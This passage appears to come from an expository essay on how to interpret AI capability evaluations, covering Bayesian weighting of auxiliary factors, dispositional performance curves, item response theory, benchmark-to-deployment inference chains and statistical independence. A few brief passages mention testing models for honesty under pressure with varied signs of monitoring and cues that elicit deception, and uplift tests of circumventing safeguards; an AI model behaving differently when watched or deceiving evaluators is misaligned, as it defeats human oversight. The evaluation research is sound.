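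Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic in which 10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock. The networks developed a general method, but answers they had memorised earlier kept worsening their performance on new sums until further training removed those answers.

Someone could abuse this idea by blaming every failure on an auxiliary factor. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell found that performance dropped when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf would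 call the counting auxiliary if the failure came from parts of the system that play no role in its normal successes. That criterion is sensible but hard to apply when nobody knows which parts do what. It is easier to give the model a tool that does the counting. If its performance recovers, that supports the counting explanation, and if not, the explanation looks much weaker.

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* proposes weighing such excuses with probabilities. An evaluator starts with a probability for each hypothesis about how the system works, considers how likely the observed result would be under each, and averages over the auxiliary factors. For a hypothesis *H*, a result *E* and auxiliary conditions *a*, this gives

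P(*H* | *E*) ∝ P(*H*) × Σₐ P(*E* | *H*, *a*) P(*a*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the sum assumes that the auxiliary conditions don't depend on *H*.

For example, an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the coding agent can do a certain long repair. A capable agent would fail 10% of the time with plenty of tokens and 90% of the time with too few, while an incapable agent would always fail. The agent fails. If the evaluator thinks the token budget was equally likely to be generous or tight, a capable agent had a 50% chance of failing. The probability that the agent is capable then falls only to 33%. If the evaluator has checked that the budget was generous, that probability falls to 9%, because the check has ruled out too few tokens as an auxiliary cause of the failure.

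According to the framework, behaviour is less informative about language models than about people. Scientists know a lot about how human attention and memory affect test results, and have good reasons to expect people to use some mental strategies rather than others. They know much less about the strategies that models learn or the effects of prompt formatting. So several hypotheses about a model's inner workings may explain its behaviour equally well, and studying its computations could do more to decide between them.

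### Whether success counts as evidence

Some critics would give even less weight to a model's successes. People formed attachments to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and critics such as Bender, Koller and Marcus warn that the same tendency leads people to see understanding that language models lack. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, interprets these critics as holding that behaviour provides no evidence of a general cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the ability is present or absent. He argues that this rule has absurd consequences.

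Let *H* be the hypothesis that a system understands language, *E* its passing a test, and *A* its having some feature that the critics consider important, such as a connection between its words and the things they refer to. Rushing expresses the rule as four conditions:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*)

P(*H* | *E*, *A*) > P(*H* | *A*)

P(*H* | not *E*, not *A*) < P(*H* | not *A*)

P(*H* | *E*, *A*) > P(*H* | *E*)

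Passing the test is not, on its own, evidence about whether a system understands. But if the system has the feature, passing is evidence that it understands, and if it lacks the feature, failing is evidence that it doesn't. Among systems that pass, those with the feature are more likely to understand.

Rushing proves that anyone who accepts all four conditions must think the feature more likely after a failure than after a pass. Suppose a critic thinks a system with the feature has a 90% chance of understanding if it passes and 60% if it fails, while a system without the feature has a 30% chance if it passes and 10% if it fails. The first condition requires the overall probability of understanding to be the same after a pass as after a failure, say 40%. After a pass, 40% must be an average of 90% and 30%, weighted by the probability that the system has the feature, so that probability is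 1/6. After a failure, 40% must be an average of 60% and 10%, so the probability is 3/5. By this reasoning, failing to answer questions is evidence that a rubbish bin has the feature, and answering them is evidence that a student lacks it.

A critic can avoid this argument by being certain that language models lack the feature and that understanding requires it. But that critic has already concluded that language models don't understand, so they don't need a rule about evidence.

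Rushing also considers a milder rule on which success counts for very little. If a pass raises the probability of understanding by a small amount ε, then

P(*H* | *E*) − P(*H* | not *E*) = ε / P(not *E*)

He argues that the absurd result usually returns if the right-hand side is close to zero, and that otherwise failure must have been very unlikely, which would mean that impressive behaviour is commonplace. This part of the argument is less convincing. Coherent text from a language model is commonplace now, and behaviour that everyone expected should not change many people's views. The result also doesn't have to return when the right-hand side is small, because the critic could hold that passing is weak evidence about understanding whether or not a system has the feature.

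His main argument shows that ignoring behaviour altogether is not a safe default for anyone with an open mind. He recommends judging a result by how the best theories of cognition would explain it, and revising those theories when a system does something that would be unlikely if they were true.

### From a yes-or-no answer to a curve

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a system either has a capability or doesn't, although the evidence for it can be stronger or weaker. Voudouris and colleagues instead want to measure how much a task can demand before the system fails. They base this on how people measure fragility, by finding the force at which an object breaks.

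They describe a disposition with the function

p(*v* | *π*, *θ*)

Here *v* is the behaviour of interest, such as repairing a fault, and *π* stands for the properties of the context that may affect it, including the task features *X*. The system's hidden properties are *θ*, which in Jo and Wilson's formula was the true score on an item. The function gives the probability of *v* for a system with properties *θ* in a context with properties *π*. To measure a disposition, an evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies *π* and records how the probability changes.

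For a capability, the relevant parts of *π* are the task's demands, and for a propensity they are incentives. Some features may belong to both groups. A longer repair, for example, is harder but also makes shortcuts more attractive. Voudouris and colleagues allow that other divisions may be useful, such as ones based on the time available or how ambiguous the prompt is.

They take three commitments from the philosophical literature on dispositions. The first, the causal basis, is that properties of the system and of its context jointly cause the behaviour. Evaluators don't need to know the mechanism, but they do need evidence that the causal relationship exists. The second, gradedness, is that dispositions come in degrees, as some glass is more fragile than other glass. The third, comparability, is that it makes sense to compare systems even if nobody has tested them in identical contexts.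 Comparison can be complicated when one agent is better at short tasks and another at long ones. An evaluator could still compare their full curves of performance against task length, but no single ranking would describe both agents.

To measure a disposition, the evaluator specifies which system to measure, proposes which features affect its behaviour, puts those features on a scale without looking at the system's results, and then varies them to see how the probability of the behaviour changes.

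For the coding agent, the evaluator might take the model together with its usual scaffolding as the system, and propose that success depends on how many changes to the code a repair needs, where each change relies on the ones before it. Counting these steps in advance, the evaluator finds that the short tasks need 2 and the long ones need 16. An S-shaped logistic curve that passes through the agent's success rates of 90% and 40% is

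p(success | *s* steps) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3.07 − 0.87 × log₂ *s*)))

Each doubling of the number of steps cuts the odds of success by a bit more than half, and the probability falls to 50% at about 12 steps.

But two points do not determine the shape of a curve. If each step instead has the same independent chance of failure, about 5%, the curve is 0.9^(*s*/2), which fits the results almost as well.

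| Steps | Logistic curve | Same risk at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 79% | 81% |
| 8 | 61% | 66% |
| 16 | 40% | 43% |
| 32 | 22% | 19% |
| 64 | 10% | 3% |
| 128 | 5% | 0.1% |

At 16 steps, the two curves differ by less than one success in 20 tasks. At 128 steps, one predicts a success rate about forty times the other's. Voudouris and colleagues call for dense sampling across the relevant range and repeated attempts at each level, which would reveal more of the curve's shape. A hundred tasks with 64 steps would also help a lot to distinguish the two curves, because one predicts about ten successes and the other about three.

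### Why ordinary scores are not enough

Voudouris and colleagues criticize how people use benchmarks such as MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems, by comparing a benchmark score to saying that a cup of tea has a temperature of 62.5%. A score of 62.5% on MATH doesn't show which properties of a problem make a system fail, just as the tea's reading gives no basis for measuring anything hotter.

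It may also be unclear whose disposition a test measures. Extending their comparison with a glass in a protective box, Voudouris and colleagues note that a hard enough shake can still break the glass, so an evaluator may want to test it both alone and in its box. The problem is worse in uplift studies, in which people attempt something dangerous, such as hacking a computer system, with an AI system's help. The outcome depends on the team's size, skill, motivation and knowledge of how to get around a model's safeguards, perhaps more than on the AI system.

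Item response theory is a more sophisticated alternative to averages. It comes from the testing of people, and it estimates the difficulty of each item along with the ability of each test-taker. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that system *j* succeeds on item *i* is

p(*v*ᵢⱼ = 1 | *θ*ⱼ, *b*ᵢ) = exp(*θ*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ) / (1 + exp(*θ*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ))

where *θ*ⱼ is the system's ability and *b*ᵢ is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the system has a 50% chance. When ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%.

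Voudouris and colleagues object to how evaluators usually estimate ability and difficulty. Both estimates come from the same table of successes and failures, so a difficult item is one that many systems failed, and an able system is one that passed items others tended to fail. Two repairs could receive the same difficulty even though one needs many steps and the other has a very vague description. Evaluators can't tell from the difficulty number how to write a new item that is equally hard, and they can't use this method for tasks whose answers nobody can check or that nobody can safely run.

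They also object that a system's estimated ability can change when evaluators add other systems to the comparison, although its capability has not changed. If the Rasch model is exactly right, however, the difference between two systems' log-odds of success on any item is *θ*ⱼ − *θ*ₖ, because the item's difficulty cancels out. Apart from sampling error, that difference should not depend on which other systems took part. The objection is stronger when the model is wrong, for instance because one system is good at long tasks and another at vague ones. The estimates then depend on which kind of system is more common in the comparison.

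The mathematics is still useful despite these problems. The coding agent's logistic curve has the same form as the Rasch model, with an ability of 3.07 and a difficulty of 0.87 × log₂ *s*. The weight of 0.87 comes from the agent's results, but the evaluator counted the steps beforehand, so anyone can write a new task and calculate its difficulty before the agent attempts it. Psychologists already use a similar method to study how people remember items while dealing with distractions. They use theory to predict which distractions will make the task harder, and a statistical model to estimate the effects.

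### Arithmetic, honesty and the choice of features

Voudouris and colleagues illustrate their approach with arithmetic. They propose that success depends on the number of steps, the number of digits and how complicated the carrying is. An evaluator would vary these and map the probability of a correct answer across them, then report that surface or a summary of it, such as the largest number of steps at which the system nearly always succeeds. The surface might show accuracy declining gradually as numbers get longer but collapsing after a certain number of steps, a difference that an average score would hide.

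Voudouris and colleagues also give an example of a propensity, honesty under pressure. The evaluator varies how strongly the user justifies a request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. The curve need not rise or fall steadily, because too much honesty can be unsafe for some tasks, as can too little. But they propose to record whether the system gives prohibited instructions. A system could refuse dishonestly or comply honestly, so their example would measure obedience to a rule better than honesty. The slip is minor in a toy example, but it shows how easily a carefully designed test can measure something other than the property it is named after.

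Other researchers have begun to develop ways to measure propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* offers a mathematical model that includes a popular item response model of capability as a special case, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a general set of propensities to replace separate lists for each problem.

The dispositional view is attractive mainly because it might let evaluators predict how a system will perform on tasks nobody has run. Engineers can estimate a material's strength without pulling it until it breaks. Voudouris and colleagues hope that evaluators could likewise vary the demands of harmless tasks that share a structure with dangerous ones, and extrapolate from the results to tasks that are too dangerous to test or too hard for people to solve.

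This works only if the evaluator has found the features that cause success and failure. Suppose that all the coding agent's 2-step repairs were in small codebases and all its 16-step repairs were in large ones. A curve based on codebase size would then fit the results as well as one based on the number of steps. But the two curves give different predictions for the company's repair, which takes 2 steps in a large codebase. The agent has about a 90% chance of success if difficulty depends on the number of steps, and about a 40% chance if it depends on codebase size. More tests of the original kind would never settle which is right. The evaluator has to vary the two features separately, by testing the agent on 2-step repairs in large codebases and 16-step repairs in small ones.

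Voudouris and colleagues accept this condition. They write that nobody yet knows which features of mathematical problems make them difficult for language models, or which cues most strongly elicit deception, and they call this gap the framework's "central scientific challenge". They take encouragement from the history of the thermometer, because early researchers had mistaken theories of heat but stated their assumptions clearly enough for others to correct them. Evaluators could correct a theory of coding difficulty in the same way, by testing models on code repairs and finding where its predictions fail. A theory about tasks that are too dangerous to run would be much harder to correct, because the first evidence against it might come from deployment.

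## The case that evaluations establish only bounded regularities

On the dispositional view, evaluators should find out which features of a task cause a system to fail. Until they do, they still have to decide how much to claim from the scores they have. On the cautious view, the coding agent's 80% score supports a claim about this agent, run in this way, on tasks from this stock. Any wider claim needs separate evidence. Someone can hold this view and still accept that AI systems have capabilities, because their claim is only that a score doesn't establish which ones.

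### A score for the whole arrangement

To test the coding agent, an evaluator fixes the model, prompt, tools, tasks and scoring rule, and runs the agent in a sandbox that blocks outside influences. This setup looks a lot like what Cartwright calls a nomological machine. She argues in *Where do laws of nature come from?* that laws hold only relative to the successful running of such a machine. If an evaluation is one, then "the agent solves about 80% of these tasks" is a fact about the whole setup and may stop being true when someone changes a part.

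She does not apply her idea to AI evaluation herself, so its use here is an analogy. The analogy also supports part of the opposing view, because the parts of her machines have stable capacities, and so something in the evaluation must have them too. But those capacities need not match the name of the test. Mars has mass, and it traces an ellipse because of where the sun is and what else is nearby, not because it has a capacity to trace ellipses. The coding agent may likewise have no general capacity to fix software, only narrower ones, such as recalling similar repairs, that produce a score of 80% when the descriptions are clear and the agent can run the code.

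Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, make a similar claim about evaluations themselves, though they get there from the theory of psychological testing. They argue that a benchmark score at best measures performance relative to one dataset and one learning problem, and that anyone who wants to conclude more must add assumptions:

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measured performance of a set of models F, written M(F), and added assumptions A together imply a conclusion I. The narrowest conclusion is about average performance on new cases from the same source as the test items. It follows if nobody used the test items to build the models, the items are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. These conditions don't support a conclusion about any other source. Researchers who treated high scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images,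 as progress in image classification needed two further inferences, one to other image-classification problems and one to image classification in general.

Low scores require equally careful interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge, every model did badly at predicting how young people's lives would turn out, and some researchers wondered whether such outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that drawing this conclusion requires ruling out other explanations, such as too little data or unrecorded influences.

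### Grue emeralds and legal reasoning

An evaluator can't put a pattern beyond doubt just by running more tests. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a reason in 1955, in what he called the new riddle of induction. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses imply different colors for an emerald first examined in 2030, and examining a million more green emeralds before then would not show which is true.

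We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a word's definition needs a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise", and would think "green" was the artificial word. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes how Goodman's attempts to disqualify "grue" on such grounds failed for this reason. Preferring the simpler hypothesis doesn't help either, because, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains, what counts as simple depends on the language.

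According to *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025), Goodman accepted that nothing guarantees the future will resemble the past, and asked instead why people treat only one of two equally supported statements as a legitimate conjecture. His own answer was entrenchment, meaning that people have a long history of successful predictions using "green" and none using "grue".

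Evaluators face the same problem with ordinary descriptions of what a model can do. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) shows this with a legal benchmark. A model scores highly on questions that come with all the relevant legal texts. It may be good at legal reasoning, at answering legal questions when someone else supplies the texts, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the results equally well, but they imply different performance when a lawyer asks the model to find the current law itself. More questions written to the same rule might never show which description is right. Similarly, if every test task for the coding agent came with a clear description of the fault, the results would fit both "repairs software" and "repairs software that comes with a clear description of the fault".

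These rivals are harder to dismiss than "grue", because they are ordinary descriptions and the narrow ones are often plausible. Entrenchment is also a worse guide here, because the good predictive record of a term like "legal reasoning" comes from people. A person who passes law exams can usually also look up a case. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* quotes a group of AI scholars who warn about a similar mistake in mathematics. A system that solves olympiad problems may get credit for expert mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability.

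Reynolds offers no general rule for choosing between rival descriptions. An evaluator can sample the cases of interest directly, vary a suspect feature, draw on background knowledge, or repeat the test with new systems, sites or periods. But the evaluator has to state exactly which cases the result is supposed to cover, so that others can look for reasons it might not hold for them.

### Sound results that do not join up

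Reynolds calls an inference projectible if the evidence justifies applying a result from certain observed cases to certain unobserved ones. Projectibility is a property of a particular inference, not of a benchmark, because the same score may be good evidence about performance on similar questions but poor evidence about performance in professional work.

A claim about deployment usually depends on several such inferences in a row, often from studies by people who never spoke to each other. Reynolds states the difficulty as a principle:

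Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Evidence can justify each of two inferences without justifying the two in sequence. Warr(C) means that the evidence justifies inference C well enough for its intended use, C₂ ∘ C₁ means C₁ followed by C₂, and the crossed arrow means "does not imply".

To check a join between two inferences, Reynolds uses five fields to compare the cases the first inference reaches with the cases the second starts from. A law firm that wants to rely on a benchmark might find the following.

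| Field | Benchmark | The firm's use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One build of a model | The model with a legal database, prompts and review by a lawyer |
| Population | New questions written from fixed templates | Two kinds of research request from the firm's records |
| Conditions | The test's prompt, settings, tools and scoring | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | Whether an answer is correct | Whether a serious defect remains in the final memo |
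| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

Both columns describe "legal tasks", but they differ in every field. Each difference needs either a study that bridges it or a good reason to think it harmless.

Reynolds gives an example in which two true results can't be combined into a meaningful rate. A model answers 90% of the benchmark's questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches a database. Multiplying these figures gives 89%, which doesn't measure how often any outcome occurs. Neither study looked for omissions. If the application also overlooks a controlling case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations in the drafts, a fifth of the final memos will be seriously defective.

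Something similar has happened with legal research tools, which companies advertised as free of hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, because the tools retrieve their material from trusted sources. Reynolds cites an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found no published evidence for those claims. They measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for both the LexisNexis and the Thomson Reuters tools, and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The databases may have been excellent, but that does not establish that a product will write accurate answers after searching them. The 17% figure is also bounded, so Reynolds declines to use it as an estimate for any other application and treats it as a reason for the firm to count hallucinations in its own study.

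The joint prediction is sometimes wrong even when all five fields match. Suppose two systems each draft 100 memos for the same requests. System A, which has the lower benchmark score, produces 40 defective drafts, and System B produces 10. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%. If that rate held for each system, 4 of A's final memos and 1 of B's would be defective. But suppose A mostly invents citations, which reviewers spot easily, and B mostly leaves out important cases, which are harder to spot. Reviewers might then catch 39 of A's 40 defects and only 6 of B's 10, leaving 1 defective memo from A and 4 from B. A firm that applied the 90% rate to both systems would choose the worse one.

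Reynolds writes the correct calculation as

P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ_d P(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) P(*D* = *d* | *B*)

where *B* is the benchmark score, *D* is the state of the draft and *Z* is the final outcome after review. The study of reviewers supplies only P(*Z* | *D*), which leaves out the score. The firm can safely use it if the score carries no further information about the final outcome once the state of the draft is known. That is false in the example, because the score is related to the kind of defect.

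A critic could reply that the fields never matched, since "draft defect" combined two outcomes that should have been separate. Reynolds accepts this and allows evaluators to repair a comparison by adding detail. But someone must already suspect that the kind of defect matters, and that suspicion cannot come from a list of fields. A firm could fill in every field carefully and still miss the difference that makes its prediction wrong. Reynolds acknowledges this limit, and also that nobody has yet tested whether people who use the audit make better decisions.

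### Testing the firm's own cases

The firm can avoid most of the chain by testing the whole workflow on its own requests. Reynolds describes a hypothetical study at an Ontario employment-law group that wants help judging whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice a dismissed employee should get. The firm keeps every component of the application unchanged and takes 200 recent requests of each kind. Before anyone sees the application's drafts, two lawyers list the authorities each memo must cite. The application writes one draft normally and another after the firm has planted similar but irrelevant cases near the top of its search results. Different lawyers review the two versions.

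The firm also sets its standard in advance. It will accept a use if it is 95% confident that fewer than 3% of final memos contain a serious defect, and if no final memo cites a source that cannot be found. It will reject a use if it is 95% confident that the rate is above 3%, or if such a citation survives review, and it will treat any other result as unresolved.

| Request | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound on the final rate | Verdict |
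|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Contract clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |

The same application passes for contract clauses and fails for notice periods, though most people would call both employment law. Combining the first and third rows would give 19 defective memos in 400, or 4.75%, which is far too high for contract clauses and far too low for notice periods. The result for contract clauses doesn't extend to another office, to drafts that nobody reviews or to a later version of the model.

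The firm's study doesn't confirm the benchmark either. The firm tested one application, whose benchmark score was the same for every request, so the score can't explain why some memos were defective and others weren't. Finding out whether benchmark scores predict defects would require testing several systems on the same requests. In Reynolds's terms, the firm's study *replaces* the inference from the benchmark. That is often better, because the firm can decide what to do about contract clauses without settling whether the model can reason about law.

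Direct testing is expensive, though Reynolds allows a cheaper study to support a narrower use. An evaluator could also keep narrowing a failed claim until it passes, so the firm has to write down its claim and its standard before seeing the results.

### What an average leaves out

Even within one evaluation, an average can discard information that a later inference needs. Suppose an evaluator adds irrelevant text to each of *N* test items and records the change in score, δᵢ, on item *i*. Reynolds contrasts the average change with the average size of the changes:

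*L* = (1/*N*) Σ δᵢ

INS = (1/*N*) Σ |δᵢ|

If scores rise by 0.20 on 50 items and fall by 0.20 on the other 50, *L* is zero and INS is 0.20. Reporting only *L* would suggest that the irrelevant text made no difference, even though it changed the score on every item.

Reynolds finds a milder version of this pattern in data from Zhang and colleagues (2026), who compared scores with and without irrelevant text for 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The median absolute change in the average score was under one percentage point, but the median INS was nearly seven points. The 32 comparisons are not independent, because they share items and involve related models. INS also uses absolute changes, which cannot cancel out, so any randomness in the models' answers would increase it.

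A different problem arises when the added text doesn't change the system's performance. In Reynolds's third example, ten items out of 100 have an expected loss of 0.80, where 1 is complete failure, both with and without the added text. *L* and INS are both zero, as they would be for a system with no serious weaknesses. Reynolds simulated a case like this, in which the true change in the worst tenth of items was zero and the true loss was 0.80. The estimates were 0.0013 and 0.7911, so an evaluator who measures both change and loss can tell a stable system from a safe one. The simulation doesn't show how often real evaluations hide such failures. But a company that reads only that the coding agent's score is "robust" to irrelevant text can't rule out that the agent fails the same important repairs every time.

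### One set of answers, several verdicts

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows what the test was meant to measure. Jo and Wilson tested how much the verdict depends on what the evaluator takes a capability to be. They gave seven small open models, with one to seven billion parameters, eight kinds of question, such as which of two words comes first alphabetically or which of two statements is sarcastic. Each question came in 20 phrasings. They then analysed the answers using four theories of capability.

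The first theory equates capability with average accuracy. The second is item response theory, which accounts for the difficulty of each question. In the third, a capability is a set of separate skills, and a model needs every skill that a question requires. The fourth is similar, but skills can also depend on one another.

The first two theories mostly ranked the models in the same order, so the choice between them wouldn't matter much to someone who only wanted to pick the best model. It mattered more for interpreting the scores. One Qwen model was as accurate at spotting sarcasm as at spotting whether any of five words belonged to a category, but its estimated ability was lower on sarcasm because those questions were easier.

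The two theories of skills gave different explanations for why models failed. Under the simpler one, poor performance at recommending similar films had to mean weak social reasoning, because the theory included no other possible cause. The richer theory added world knowledge as a possible cause, and the same answers then produced much higher scores for social reasoning. A developer trying to fix the weakness would train the model on different things depending on which theory the evaluator had picked. The developer couldn't determine from the data which theory was right, since Jo and Wilson had drawn both maps of the skills themselves as illustrations.

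A model's accuracy on the original wording also differed from its average over the other phrasings by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction varied with the model and the task. On questions about causation, a smaller Qwen model and a smaller Gemma model each scored higher than a larger model from the same family on the original wording, but lower when accuracy was averaged over the phrasings. A brief check on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini found shifts of up to about 8 points for film recommendations and somewhat larger ones for hard science questions. These models are all well behind the current frontier, so the shifts may differ in size for newer ones.

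Jo and Wilson consider the objection that benchmarks should simply predict what happens in use, whatever they measure. They agree that such predictions matter, but think an explicit theory makes clear what an evaluator is predicting. They want evaluators to publish a card stating what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation they held fixed or averaged over, and whether other reasonable theories lead to the same conclusion.

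### Giving a capability its content

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks evaluators can still talk about capabilities even if the same answers support several accounts of a system's skills. On this view, they need not report only what happened on the test, or assume that capabilities are real things inside a model.

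Freiesleben places his view between two others from the theory of psychological testing. Denny Borsboom holds that a test measures a capability only if the capability exists and causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow behaviour such as addition, but nothing comparable for reasoning. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score. Reynolds adopts this approach, but Freiesleben objects that it gives evaluators little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

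His own choice is the nomological network, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. (It shares only the Greek root for "law" with Cartwright's nomological machines.) In this network, a capability gets its meaning from its relations to other capabilities and to things people can observe. In the leading theory of human abilities, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, reasoning is a combination of narrow tasks, such as continuing sequences and solving logic puzzles, and people who reason well also tend to have good working memory. On this view, claiming that a model can reason means claiming that its scores fit this pattern.

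The evaluator first writes down the network and then designs a benchmark for each narrow task. Each benchmark must cover its task fairly and agree with other benchmarks of the same task. Scores used to predict a real-world outcome, such as how well a model fills in tax forms, must also correlate with that outcome. The evaluator then combines the task scores into a reasoning score, computes it for many models, and checks whether it rises and falls with working memory and is unrelated to, say, emotional intelligence.

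The last step is to resolve conflicts between test results and theory. Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which doesn't fit the human pattern. The tests may be bad, the theory may not apply to language models, or both. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable for now, but an evaluator who always blamed the tests would never find out if the theory was wrong, so it would be better to say in advance which results would count against it.

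The early evidence that Reynolds collects is mixed. Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests and found that models that did well on one tended to do well on the others, as people do, but they couldn't interpret the groups of abilities beneath this general pattern. Krakauer (2026), in what he calls a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, found that a single dimension accounted for 92% of the variation between models from 2023 and 2024. The figure fell to 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, so a network that fits one generation of models may not fit the next.

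A network can also be internally consistent and still mislead people about behaviour. Jung and colleagues (2026) gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people. The scores correlated much as theory predicted. For example, models that scored high on sexism tended to score high on racism. But the scores didn't correctly rank the models by their behaviour in matched practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Freiesleben could fairly reply that his method requires a check against real outcomes, which these questionnaires would have failed. In that case, the user's protection comes from that check, and correlations between tests can't replace it.

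### Tasks that nobody can run

Defenders of dispositions have a strong reply to this caution. Voudouris and colleagues argue that current methods struggle where they matter most, on tasks beyond human ability and in areas where testing is dangerous or prohibited. Nobody can sample 200 attempts to build a biological weapon the way a law firm can sample 200 of its own requests. If results applied only under the test conditions, evaluators could tell a regulator nothing about such cases, and the regulator must still decide whether to allow the system.

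If taken to its limit, the cautious view would make evaluation results unusable even in ordinary cases. Next week's requests always differ from last week's in some way, and a firm would need separate evidence about every difference. Reynolds avoids this by asking only about differences that someone has reason to think could matter, given past failures and knowledge of the field. But that knowledge is much the same as the theory of task features that Voudouris and colleagues want to build, so both sides need it.

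The cautious side can say that needing a prediction is not evidence for it. Engineers can predict when a beam will break because people have broken many samples of similar material. No comparable record exists for dangerous tasks. Until someone shows which features those tasks share with harmless ones, an extrapolation from harmless tasks to dangerous ones is a hypothesis, and the claim about the dangerous task is, in Reynolds's terms, unresolved.

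A developer who can't tell whether a system would help an attacker can still decide whether to withhold it, restrict who uses it or gather more evidence, based on how bad each mistake would be. The developer can also test the extrapolation before relying on it. For example, a developer might fit a curve to code repairs that relates success to the number of steps. There is some reason to trust the curve for cyberattacks if it also predicts success on many other harmless kinds of task, but little reason if it fails on another one.

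Suppose a curve fitted to harmless repair tasks gives the coding agent a 40% chance of completing a 16-step attack. The estimate is right only if a 16-step attack is about as hard for the agent as a 16-step repair, and if the agent is about as likely to attempt it. More harmless tasks can make these assumptions more or less plausible, but they can't directly test whether the agent would attempt and complete an attack.

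## The independence assumption in inductive inference

Forecasts about ordinary deployment, like forecasts about attacks that nobody can run, depend on an assumption that links observed cases to unobserved ones. Evaluators often leave this assumption unstated. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that every inference from observed to unobserved cases needs such an assumption.

### Why a record of past cases is not enough

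Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* discusses Hume's example of bread. All the bread of a certain appearance that someone has eaten has nourished them, so they expect the next piece to do the same. They rely on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning can't establish this principle, because supposing that the next piece will be poisonous involves no contradiction. Experience can't establish it either, since anyone who argues that the principle will hold in future because it has held in the past is already using it.

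Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has answered Hume, but probability theory can make the assumption precise. A series of results is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of the results, so that a success followed by a failure is as likely as a failure followed by a success. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series as exchangeable is reasoning as if each result were an independent draw with the same unknown success rate. Past results help predict the next one because they are evidence about the rate they share. If every possible rate seemed equally likely before the test, the coding agent's 80 successes in 100 attempts imply a probability of 81/102, or about 79%, that it will succeed on the next task.

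Henderson notes that exchangeability is a natural way to formalise Hume's principle. It doesn't solve Hume's problem, because the mathematics can't show which cases are exchangeable. To apply the 79% to its own code, the software company would have to treat the test tasks and its own tasks as one shuffled series, which makes no sense if it knows that its own tasks are longer. It might still treat the short tasks from both sources as exchangeable with each other, and likewise the long ones, which statisticians call partial exchangeability.

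A forecast from test results usually relies on three claims about independence, which people often confuse. The first is that results on different test tasks are independent of one another. The second is that the test tasks and the deployment tasks come from the same population. The third, the independence assumption itself, is that, given a task's measured features, performance doesn't depend on whether the task occurs in the test or in deployment. Each claim can fail while the others hold, and each failure needs a different remedy.

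### Test tasks that resemble each other

The usual margin of error assumes that test questions are drawn independently and at random from a larger, unseen population, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls a super-population. Real tests often violate this assumption because they include several tasks written from one template or several questions about one passage. Suppose the coding agent's 100 tasks come in 10 families of 10, and each family uses a single codebase. An agent that misunderstands a codebase may then fail most of the tasks in that family.

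Let *m* be the number of tasks in a family and ρ the correlation between results in the same family. If ρ is 0, two tasks from the same family are no more alike than two from different families, and if ρ is 1, they always succeed or fail together. If a single result has variance σ², the total for a family has variance

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ²

The second term is there because each of the *m* results varies together with *m* − 1 others. Dividing by *m*σ², the variance for independent tasks, gives the design effect:

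1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 100 tasks therefore carry about as much information as 18 independent ones (100/5.5). The 95% interval around the agent's score of 80% widens from 71–87% to roughly 57–92%.

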